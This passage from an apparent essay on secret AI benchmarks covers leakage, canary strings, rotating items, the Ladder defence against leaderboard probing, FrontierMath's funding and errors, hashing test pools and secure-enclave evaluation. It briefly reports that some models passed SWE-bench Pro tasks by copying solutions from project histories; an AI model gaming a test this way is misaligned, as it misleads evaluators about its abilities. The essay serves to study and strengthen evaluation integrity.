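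A developer can receive an entire semi-private set the first time its model takes the test. Sending a random third of the tasks each time would slow this down only slightly, since the developer would have received about 70% of the tasks after three runs and about 87% after five. The evaluator sends only the questions, so a developer that kept them would still have to work out the answers. That offers some protection when the questions are very hard, but little with ARC's puzzles, which people can solve.

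#### What developers can promise

ARC Prize requires every company it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means keeping no logs of the test prompts. OpenAI offers some testers the same arrangement. A promise not to train on the prompts is weaker, because a company that keeps logs could still use them to learn what the test covers, write similar questions, or try out new models before release.

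The promises are still useful even though the evaluator can't check either one from outside. Contamination is often accidental, and a company that deletes its prompts can't later add them to its training data by mistake. A company that deliberately kept them would be breaking a contract, and a single employee could expose the breach. Still, a software fault or an exception for monitoring misuse could leave copies behind. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that some risk of leakage remains for the semi-private tasks.

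#### What canary strings can detect

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random sequence of characters, that an evaluator puts in its test files. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, the developer probably trained it on at least one such file.

A canary string protects only the files that contain it. Someone who copies the questions onto a forum will probably leave the string out, and a developer that wants to cheat can delete it and keep the questions. A model can also learn from a file without memorising a random sequence in it, so failure to reproduce the string is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the questions. A model that does reproduce the string may have learned it from a web page about the benchmark rather than from the test files.

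Canary strings are even less useful when the evaluator tests through an API, because the string normally stays in the evaluator's files. The evaluator could add it to every prompt, which would help an honest developer remove the prompts from its logs but would also reveal the test to any model that recognised the string.

#### Comparing public and private halves

Evaluators can also look for signs that test inputs have leaked. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark whose makers published half the test set and kept the other half private. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it.

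The comparison can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose each half has 400 questions and a model's true accuracy is 60%. The two scores could differ by up to about 7 points by chance, so a leak that added 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The method also fails if the developer has logged the private half and trained on both, because both scores would then rise.

### Replacing items at regular intervals

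An evaluator can use each test item for a few months and then retire it, instead of keeping it secret for years. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis, language and following instructions. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. *Position* (2026) describes the same schedule in May 2026. The organisers wait a month before publishing each new batch, so about a sixth of the current test is always unpublished.

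The schedule helps most when a model's training data ends some time before the test. If LiveBench replaced exactly a sixth of its questions every month, then training data that ended three months before an update could include at most two of the six batches in use just after it. Training data that ended five months before the update couldn't include any of them in published form.

A model could still have seen the material behind LiveBench's questions. Many of them are based on recent sources such as news articles, film plots and the abstracts of scientific papers. Some of the maths questions are reworded problems from school competitions held in the previous 11 months, and the original solutions may already be online. Evaluators also have to send the unpublished batch to developers' servers during testing, so it is semi-private and has the same weakness as ARC Prize's tasks.

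Many of the questions are easy to replace because a program can write them. In one task, the program inserts spelling mistakes into a new abstract, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the correct answer. But a developer can use the same method to make thousands of practice questions, and using new abstracts doesn't prevent this. White and colleagues also add new kinds of task and harder versions of old ones.

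LiveBench's makers choose tasks to replace mainly by age and by how easy current models find them. The test therefore tends to get harder, and a model that scored 60% in March and 55% in June may not have got worse. To keep the ranking fair, the organisers also have to run older models on the new questions. They plan for up to 50 models and 200 questions a month, or 10,000 answers, and the new questions also have to be written and checked. Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench depends on a single team's willingness to keep doing this work.

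### Drawing a secret sample from a large pool

An evaluator with a large pool of test items can avoid exposing more than a small part of it in each test. For example, it can wait until the developer has submitted its model, draw 100 items at random from a pool of 10,000, run them, and make a new draw for the next test. If the developer had obtained 500 of the items, an average of five would appear in each draw. If its model got all five right instead of its usual 60%, its score would rise by 2 percentage points.

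The protection weakens with each draw the evaluator sends through an API. After 20 draws, the developer would have received about 18% of the pool. Even one sample of 100 would give the developer a fair idea of the mix of item types in the pool.

Auditing standards require financial auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, for example by visiting a site unannounced or examining accounts normally too small to attract attention. A company that knew which invoices its auditor would check could keep only those in order. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for AI audits, so that companies can't game the criteria.

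#### Why a random draw can reward unlisted abilities

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) uses a game between an evaluator and a developer to compare published tests with randomly drawn ones. First, the evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will choose tasks. The developer then decides what kind of model to build. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks, and the developer's payoff is its model's score. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by importance, but neither side knows all of those tasks.

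Suppose a developer can spend the rest of its training budget on improving its model's English or Welsh. If the evaluator publishes a test entirely in English, better Welsh adds nothing to the score, so the developer will spend the whole budget on English, however many people need Welsh. Truong and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed, published test that leaves something out, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society.

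Now suppose the evaluator draws one task from a list the developer hasn't seen, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance the task will be in Welsh. Improving the model's Welsh by 20 points raises the expected score by 2 points, so the developer has a reason to do it.

A developer has a reason to prepare for a Welsh test if it believes the evaluator might have one, even if the evaluator doesn't. A random draw can therefore encourage abilities the evaluator never thought of, because developers often know about more tasks than evaluators do and may assume evaluators know about them too.

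Secrecy conflicts with the case for publishing a test's design. Readers need to know that every question was in English to interpret the score. But if the evaluator publishes that fact, the developer also learns that it can neglect other languages, such as Welsh, without lowering its score. An evaluator could reduce the conflict by describing the test's coverage only afterward, though this would help only once if it reused the same pool of questions.

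#### How quickly revealed tasks weaken the incentive

Truong and colleagues define the loss as the gap in average performance, on the tasks that matter, between the best model for society and the model the developer builds. They prove that the loss is at most 4BD. B is the largest difference in performance between any two models on any one task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from what matters to society, as the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match.

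Suppose the developer first believes that the test reflects exactly what matters to society, so D is zero. After each round it sees which tasks the evaluator used and adjusts its beliefs. Once it has seen m tasks, with F possible tasks in total, its belief is a weighted average. The tasks it has seen get a weight of m/(m + F), and its original belief gets the rest. D can't be larger than that first weight, so:

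loss ≤ 4Bm/(m + F)

If there are 10,000 possible tasks and the evaluator reveals 100 in each round, m/(m + F) is 9% after 10 rounds, and the bound is 36% of B. After 100 rounds, the fraction is 50% and the bound is 2B. The loss can't exceed B, so the bound is informative only while m is below F/3, which in this example is until the 34th round. A tighter version of the argument gives a bound of 2Bm/(m + F), which is informative until m reaches F.

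The evaluator can slow the loss by revealing fewer tasks per round, but this makes its scores noisier. The table shows this trade-off for 10,000 possible tasks, with margins of error at 95% confidence for a model that passes half of its tasks.

| Tasks revealed per round | Margin of error | m/(m + F) after 10 rounds | m/(m + F) after 100 rounds | Rounds in which the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
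| 25 | ±20 points | 2.4% | 20% | 133 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 9.1% | 50% | 33 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 29% | 80% | 8 |

Cutting the number of tasks from 400 to 25 makes the bound last about 16 times as long but quadruples the margin of error. With 25 tasks, readers couldn't reliably tell a model that passes 50% of all tasks from one that passes 60%.

#### Changing what the test covers

The evaluator can also keep shifting the test towards neglected areas, which Truong and colleagues suggest finding through reports of failures in use and regular reviews of coverage. If the evaluator changes a tenth of the mix each round, the developer's older observations go out of date. With 100 tasks a round, the number of observed tasks that are still useful to the developer levels off at about 1,000, and m/(m + F) stays near 9% however long the testing continues.

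Replacing tasks encourages developers to improve a wider range of a model's abilities only if the new tasks test different abilities from the old ones. An evaluator that replaces each spelling question with another prevents memorisation, but gives the developer no reason to improve the model at anything except spelling.

Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for how many tasks to use in each round. They tested it in simulations with 400 tasks, based on 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. When the evaluator corrected 1% of the mix per round, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but 3 worked best. At 10%, it gave about 12, but 34 worked best. Truong and colleagues say that in the second case a wide range of choices did almost equally well. Evaluators should still treat the formula as a rough guide.

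#### Doubts about the model's assumptions

The bound assumes that the developer changes its belief very slowly. In the proof, the developer gives its original belief as much weight as F observations, so it would have to see 10,000 tasks before it trusted the evidence as much as its first guess. As worded, however, the theorem gives the original belief the weight of only one observation. The fraction would then be m/(m + 1), which is 50% after a single task, so the bound would be useless from the start. Real developers probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

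Tasks also resemble one another, so a developer can learn about many from a few. If the 10,000 tasks come from 20 subjects, one sample of 100 will probably include nearly all the subjects and show roughly how common each one is. For predicting the subjects, F is closer to 20 than to 10,000, and the fraction reaches 83% after the first round. Truong and colleagues use this resemblance to argue that an evaluator needs to cover only a small number of underlying skills, and the resemblance should help the developer just as much.

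Published tests are less harmful than the model implies, for two reasons. The simulated developer cares only about its score, but real companies also have customers, who will complain about bad Welsh whether or not anyone tests it. The simulated developer also can't improve one skill without making another worse, while real training often improves several at once.

The argument for secrecy is also weaker if developers don't believe that evaluators might test for more than they disclose. A small group that has a week of access and usually uses public benchmarks may struggle to convince developers of this. The model gives a good reason to keep developers uncertain about a test's coverage, but its numbers shouldn't determine how often an evaluator replaces its tasks.

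### How scores leak information

Developers can learn about hidden items from scores alone. The ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. One score reveals very little, but a team that keeps changing its system and checking the score can gradually work out what works on the hidden tasks. The paper presents this as a serious risk, not as a measured effect.

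*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests in which entrants see the questions but not the answers. The attack can raise an entrant's score without any skill at the task. Suppose there are 4,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits many complete sets of random guesses, each of which scores close to 50%. The entrant keeps the sets that score above 50% and, for each question, chooses the answer that most of those sets gave.

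Each set of answers the entrant keeps is right slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote among the sets is right more often than any single set. By a rough calculation, after 400 submissions the entrant could score about 57% on these questions while still scoring 50% on any others. The attack works faster on smaller tests. With 100 questions, the entrant could reach roughly 70% after 100 submissions. It is much less effective on puzzles like ARC's, because a random grid is almost never correct and the entrant's guesses would keep scoring zero.

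#### The Ladder method

Blum and Hardt's solution is to report a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set step, such as 1 percentage point, which the organiser chooses in advance. If the entrant's best reported score is 70% and its next submission gets 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. If a later submission gets 71.4%, the leaderboard shows 71%, because the method also rounds scores to the nearest step.

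The entrant therefore usually learns only that a submission isn't a clear improvement. Even without a minimum step, only six or seven of 400 sets of random guesses would, on average, beat every earlier set. The attacker could use only those six or seven, compared with about 200 on an ordinary leaderboard.

With k submissions and n hidden answers, the attack can cause an error in an ordinary leaderboard that grows with √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions doubles the error. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. With 4,000 answers, going from 400 to 1,600 submissions raises that limit by only about 3%.

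Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets its own step, using roughly one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning contest on Kaggle, and the ranking barely changed. Entrants had overfitted very little in that contest, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking. The evidence that it protects against gaming comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

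*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports an attack that defeats the Ladder when the hidden set is small, which matters for AI evaluators with only 100 or so tasks. It proposes reporting an estimate based on random resampling of the hidden answers instead of the exact score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the Ladder and proves a better error rate. Halving the guaranteed error bound then takes a little under six times as many hidden answers, instead of about eight.

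The Ladder suits trial submissions better than published evaluations. If a company releases a model that is worse than its last one, the Ladder would keep showing the old score, but the public needs the new one. An evaluator could use the Ladder while a developer is still trying out versions, then test the released model once on separate items and publish the exact result. This would limit what the developer learns from its scores, but the evaluator would still need sequestration, or a promise it trusts, to keep the items out of the developer's logs.

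## How to check a test that outsiders cannot see

Hiding test items keeps developers from preparing for them, but it also means outsiders can't check them. Readers don't know whether the answer key is right, or whether the evaluator picked the kind of question that one model handles well. That model's developer may be a paying client of the evaluator, or may even have a copy of the questions when its rivals don't. Readers can't tell any of this from the published score.

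FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an unusually well-documented example because Epoch has published the terms of OpenAI's access to the problems and the errors Epoch later found in those problems.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. A program could check every answer, and a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing one. No model that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

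On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath and featured the result in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A new version of the FrontierMath paper released the same day thanked OpenAI for its support, which Epoch had not publicly mentioned before. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January 2025. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and kept their problems out of emails and online editors, but many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

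Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied beneath the post that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the funder or the funder's access to the problems until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had all of the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. An independent reviewer therefore could not have checked the benchmark without the agreement of OpenAI, whose models it was used to rank.

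Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written promise would be hard to check, and that companies often don't notice what they have trained on. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without breaking that promise. It could run the benchmark on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test a finished model.

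Epoch couldn't use the held-out problems to check OpenAI's score at the time because it was still preparing them. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, wrote in January 2025 that he believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

When Epoch tested o3 in April, the model scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had used a pre-release version of the model in December. The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* add that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and that the two tests may have covered different problems (180 for OpenAI, 290 for Epoch). These explanations are reasonable, and the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But outsiders couldn't run the problems themselves to find out which explanation mattered most.

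### What the held-out problems can show

Epoch has since compared OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. FrontierMath is divided into Tiers 1–3 and a much harder Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and nothing from the other 20. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

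| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, its models should have done better on those problems. On Tier 4, they did much worse on them than on the 20 held-out problems. That is some reassurance, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could mask a real advantage. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the two groups for models from companies that have seen neither. If those models also do better on the held-out problems by a similar amount, the difference comes from the problems themselves.

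For Tiers 1–3, Epoch randomly chose which solutions to withhold from OpenAI, so the problems with withheld solutions should be about as hard as the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The difference isn't statistically significant, as Epoch reports, but with only 53 solutions withheld, its margin of error is about 15 points. The result is therefore consistent with no advantage and also with a 25-point advantage. Withholding half of the 290 solutions would have reduced the margin only to about 12 points.

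### Errors in 42% of the problems

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch used it. In 2024, Epoch had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 in 20 of those problems. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate in other major benchmarks.

The true figure was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. If the problems in the 2024 sample had errors at the same rate as the rest, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in eight.

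Because of the errors, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored 58%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 50% on Tiers 1–3. The highest possible score may have been above 58%, since some of the errors may not have affected the answer. Errors could also change comparisons between models. When Epoch repaired a faulty grading program for one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem without getting credit.

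OpenAI's access also matters because a developer that can read the answer key can find mistakes in it. It can then discount its model's failures on the faulty problems, while a rival without access may spend weeks trying to fix answers that were already right.

### Whether openness finds errors sooner

A month after Epoch's correction, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark it had recommended after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from real changes to software projects, and anyone can read the 731 tasks in its public set.

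OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a method for finding broken tasks in a benchmark. An automated filter read the instructions, the checks and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before reading the filter's analysis. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

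The share could be higher still, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The best model had also passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%), which is odd because only 482 are sound if the engineers were right. The model must then have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of those passes could be honest, since one common fault was a check so weak that an incomplete repair would pass. Where the checks demand details that the instructions leave out, the model more likely guessed the details or had seen the original code.

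Errors in public tests do not always come out much sooner than errors in private ones. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro when the benchmark was about ten months old, while FrontierMath's errors took 19 months to come out. But SWE-bench Verified was also public, and OpenAI took about 18 months to publish its audit of that benchmark. One of FrontierMath's public problems also contained an error that Epoch corrected only in January 2026, nearly 11 months after the date on that version of the public set. Several models had correctly answered the problem as Epoch misstated it.

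Publishing the items allows people other than the maker to check them, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. OpenAI didn't build SWE-bench Pro, but it could audit the public tasks without Scale AI's permission. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. In contrast, only Epoch and OpenAI could have checked the items in FrontierMath.

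Better models probably did more than openness to expose these errors in 2026. Both reviews used AI to search for faults, and OpenAI writes that this makes flaws much easier to detect than they were even recently. An evaluator with a hidden pool can use the same method, but it has to be careful about where the model runs, because sending its questions and answer key to a developer's servers gives away more than an ordinary test would.

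### When the evaluator also sells training data

FrontierMath had one funder with special access, but some private evaluators have many clients among the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) examines firms such as Scale AI, which sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Even if such a firm does not deliberately favour its clients, its tests may contain questions similar to those in the data it sells. It may also employ the same people to write training examples and to judge models' answers, and those people will tend to prefer answers like their own.

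Bansal and Maini simulated the last of these problems, using GPT-4o in place of one data company's human staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude picked the better answer to each question.

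GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred its own copy 60.9% of the time. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals, so the difference between them can't reflect how the two models judge, as Bansal and Maini suggest it may. The experiment also can't show which judge was biased. GPT-4o was biased if the copy trained on Claude's answers was really better, whereas Claude was biased if the two copies were equally good.

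In the experiment, changing the judge moved each copy's share of the votes by almost 12 points, enough to turn a near tie into a clear win. Both simulated companies acted in good faith, with no overlap between the questions they sold and the questions they tested. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because two pools of human staff might differ less than GPT-4o and Claude do.

Private curators can defend their approach well. A company that employs specialists can write hard new questions and keep them secret, which helps prevent the kind of inflated scores that Scale AI's researchers found on public arithmetic problems. Open alternatives also have conflicts and weaknesses. Bansal and Maini themselves note that nobody knows who votes on Chatbot Arena, and that a dishonest voter can get a model to reveal its name before voting for it. A data company also has a reputation to protect,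 because its rankings would be worthless to clients if buyers stopped believing them.

I think this justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the customers' identities. Scale AI could disclose which companies on a leaderboard buy its data, and whether the same staff work on the leaderboard and data sales, without revealing any questions. Bansal and Maini suggest publishing a statement of financial interests and putting a barrier between the two sides of the business, as financial firms do.

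A developer can pay for a test without corrupting the result. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath, and the model scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Readers can give such a result more weight because they know the terms.

### Letting some outsiders see some of the items

The simplest way to check a secret test is to show it to an independent reviewer, who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads a random sample of the items and answer keys, and publishes an opinion on them. The sample can be small if faults are common. If 42% of the items in a pool are faulty, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty item more than 99% of the time.

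Reviewers can miss faults in the items they check. Epoch's reviewers in 2024 found errors in only 5% of the problems they read. At that rate, reviewers would find nothing wrong in a set of ten items about 60% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report how the reviewers worked as well as what they concluded. It can also test them by planting a few items with known errors and counting how many they catch. If they catch only one in eight, readers will know that a report of no errors doesn't prove the pool has none.

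An evaluator can also publish items after it has stopped using them. Anyone can then check them, though only after people have relied on the results. The published items will make the test look worse than it is if they were dropped for being faulty, and better if they were the best ones. Choosing which items to retire at random avoids both problems. If outsiders find no faults in 30 items retired at random, they can be fairly confident that less than about 10% of the pool is faulty, again assuming that they would recognise a fault.

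In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that they posed ten research problems with no published solutions, and kept their own solutions encrypted for a week while people tried AI systems on the problems, before releasing them. In the organisers' own trials, AI systems had confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up. OpenAI thought at least six of its proofs were probably right, but other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Because the problems and solutions were public, outside experts could argue about the mathematics directly. They couldn't tell from these how much help OpenAI's models had received from the human experts working with them, although the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

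A third option is a public twin, a second set that the evaluator builds in the same way as the hidden one and publishes at the start. Readers can study the twin to see what the hidden items are like, but they can draw conclusions about the hidden set only if the evaluator split one pool between the two at random. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks according to Tessl, so more than 1,100 lie outside the public set that OpenAI audited. If the split had been random, the audit would be strong evidence that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. But some of them come from companies' private code, where the instructions and checks may be better or worse. FrontierMath's public problems are meant to illustrate the rest, but there are only 12, too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

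### Publishing a fingerprint of the pool

None of these checks would reveal whether an evaluator swapped items after seeing how a client's model did on them. An evaluator can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the pool before the test. The hash is a short code computed from the pool's file. The same file always gives the same code, and any change to the file gives a different one.

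In a simplified version, suppose a pool has four items, stored as the numbers 17, 4, 29 and 8. The evaluator starts from zero and, for each item in turn, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the item, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The total is 17 after the first item, then 531, 538 and 734, so the evaluator publishes 734. If the evaluator later changes the third item from 29 to 30, the final total becomes 765, and anyone who has both the pool and the published number can see that the pool changed.

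An evaluator could easily cheat the toy version. After changing the third item to 30, it could change the last item from 8 to 974 to bring the total back to 734. Real hash functions prevent this. The widely used SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same output. The code also reveals nothing useful about a long file, so the evaluator can publish it without exposing the items.

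A fingerprint is most useful together with a random draw. For a pool of 1,000 items, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. It numbers the items, publishes the fingerprint of the whole pool, and announces that it will use 100 items, chosen by the numbers in a particular lottery draw on a later date.
2. The developer freezes its model and publishes a fingerprint of the model file.
3. The lottery draw takes place. Anyone can now combine the winning numbers with each item's number, hash the results, and see which 100 items have the lowest codes.
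4. The evaluator runs those 100 items and reports the score.
5. A reviewer, or the public once the evaluator retires the pool, gets the full file, recalculates its fingerprint, and checks that the evaluator used the right 100 items.

The freeze has to come before the draw, because otherwise a developer that had obtained the pool could train on the chosen items. The draw also has to come from outside the evaluator. An evaluator that already knew how a model did on every item could try 1,000 random draws in private and report the highest-scoring one. For a model that gets 60% of the pool right, this would typically raise the score by about 15 points, and the draw would still look random to everyone else.

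If the evaluator wants to show a reviewer a few items without revealing the rest, it can hash each item separately. It should add a long random code to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that a certain question was in the pool could hash that question and look for a match.

A fingerprint can prove that the items were not changed, but not that they were good. Just before its June 2026 correction, Epoch could have published a valid fingerprint of all 350 FrontierMath problems, 147 of which were faulty. An evaluator could also fingerprint a pool that it had designed around one client's strengths or had already shown to that client. A dishonest evaluator might fingerprint several pools and later mention only the one that gave the result it wanted, so the fingerprints need to go in a public register that keeps every entry.

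Correcting even a single typing error changes the fingerprint, so the evaluator would have to publish a new one with a list of what it changed and why, like the one Epoch published in June 2026. This is extra work, but it stops an evaluator from passing off a convenient replacement as a correction.

### Testing without either side seeing the other's secrets

The fingerprint of a model file doesn't help much if the developer runs the model on its own servers, since outsiders can't tell which file the servers are using. Running the model on the evaluator's machines solves that, but only for developers willing to hand over the model.

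In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep secret. A developer may want to hide the model's weights, how it trained the model, and even which version it is using. The evaluator needs to know the version, and may need a copy without safeguards or a view of the model's internal activity. The evaluator also wants to hide the test items and sometimes the scoring method. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most work on access has tried to protect developers and has neglected evaluators. They add that some of these conflicts have simple solutions. For example, a developer can give each version of a model an arbitrary label, so that evaluators can identify the version without learning how it works.

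Resolving the harder conflicts may require special hardware. Some processors can set up a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the owner of the computer can't read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how an evaluator and a developer who don't trust each other could use one.

The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip then signs a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract from the chip. The developer and the evaluator check this statement. If both are satisfied, the developer encrypts its model and the evaluator encrypts its test so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. It also signs a record linking the result to fingerprints of the model and the test, and adds the record to a public log. Customers who later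 use the model through another enclave can check that it is the one in the record, so the developer can't secretly sell them a different version.

#### What the trials found

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud service and tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The test cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary run ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, compared with $0.12). The enclave made the test about 2.2 times as expensive as running it on the same type of processor without one. The enclave also couldn't use a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, which multiplied the cost by another 21.7.

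It was also about 110 times slower, at fewer than two tokens a second. That is tolerable for short multiple-choice questions, but Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on one FrontierMath problem, which would take about six days at this speed.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on ordinary hardware. Chance explains part of that difference, since the compressed model's score varied by as much as four points between set-ups. But an evaluator can't assume that a score for the compressed model applies to the version being sold.

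Newer graphics processors also have secure enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect them to cut the overhead to as little as five times the ordinary cost. When they wrote, a protected model still had to fit on a single graphics processor, which rules out the largest models. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into earlier enclaves. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make the result harder to fake, but it would also put the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one machine could expose them.

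The first trial with a major AI developer used no real secrets. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes a pilot it worked on with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They used secure graphics processors, but the model was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not reached the main goal of protecting both sides' confidential material.

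In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. It worked with OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the auditing institute AVERI and the benchmark consortium MLCommons to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Google DeepMind calls this the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The trial is an advance on the earlier pilot, but Flash Lite models are among Google's smaller, cheaper models, so it doesn't yet show that the method works for the largest systems.

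The technology has taken years and a lot of money to develop. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* reproduces the record of a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined's work on secure evaluation. The grant pays for building the system, so it is a poor guide to the price of a single test. NIST is working with OpenMined, partly to inform future voluntary standards. If the software becomes standard, smaller evaluators may be able to use it without building their own.

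#### Finding mistakes in a sealed test

Secure computing makes faulty test items even harder to find. People often discover them by reading models' answers. OpenAI's filter for SWE-bench Pro examined the models' attempts, and a wrong answer key often becomes obvious when several strong models give the same answer and the key marks it wrong. If the enclave releases only an overall score, the evaluator never sees those answers. The developer can't complain about a bad question either, because it doesn't know what the question was.

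The enclave could be set to release more, but every extra output reveals something about the model or the test. As a reasonable compromise, both sides could agree beforehand that the enclave will flag any item on which several models give the same unexpected answer, and send only those items to an independent reviewer. The evaluator would also need to have the pool reviewed before sealing it, because the enclave wouldn't flag a faulty item that models fail in different ways.

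## What evaluators should disclose, and to whom

An evaluator that keeps its test items secret should still disclose information about them. Readers rely on the result, the developer may want to contest it, other evaluators may want to repeat the work, and regulators may have to act on the result. Each group needs different parts of the evaluation record, and only some of those parts would reveal the test items.

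### Why each audience has a claim

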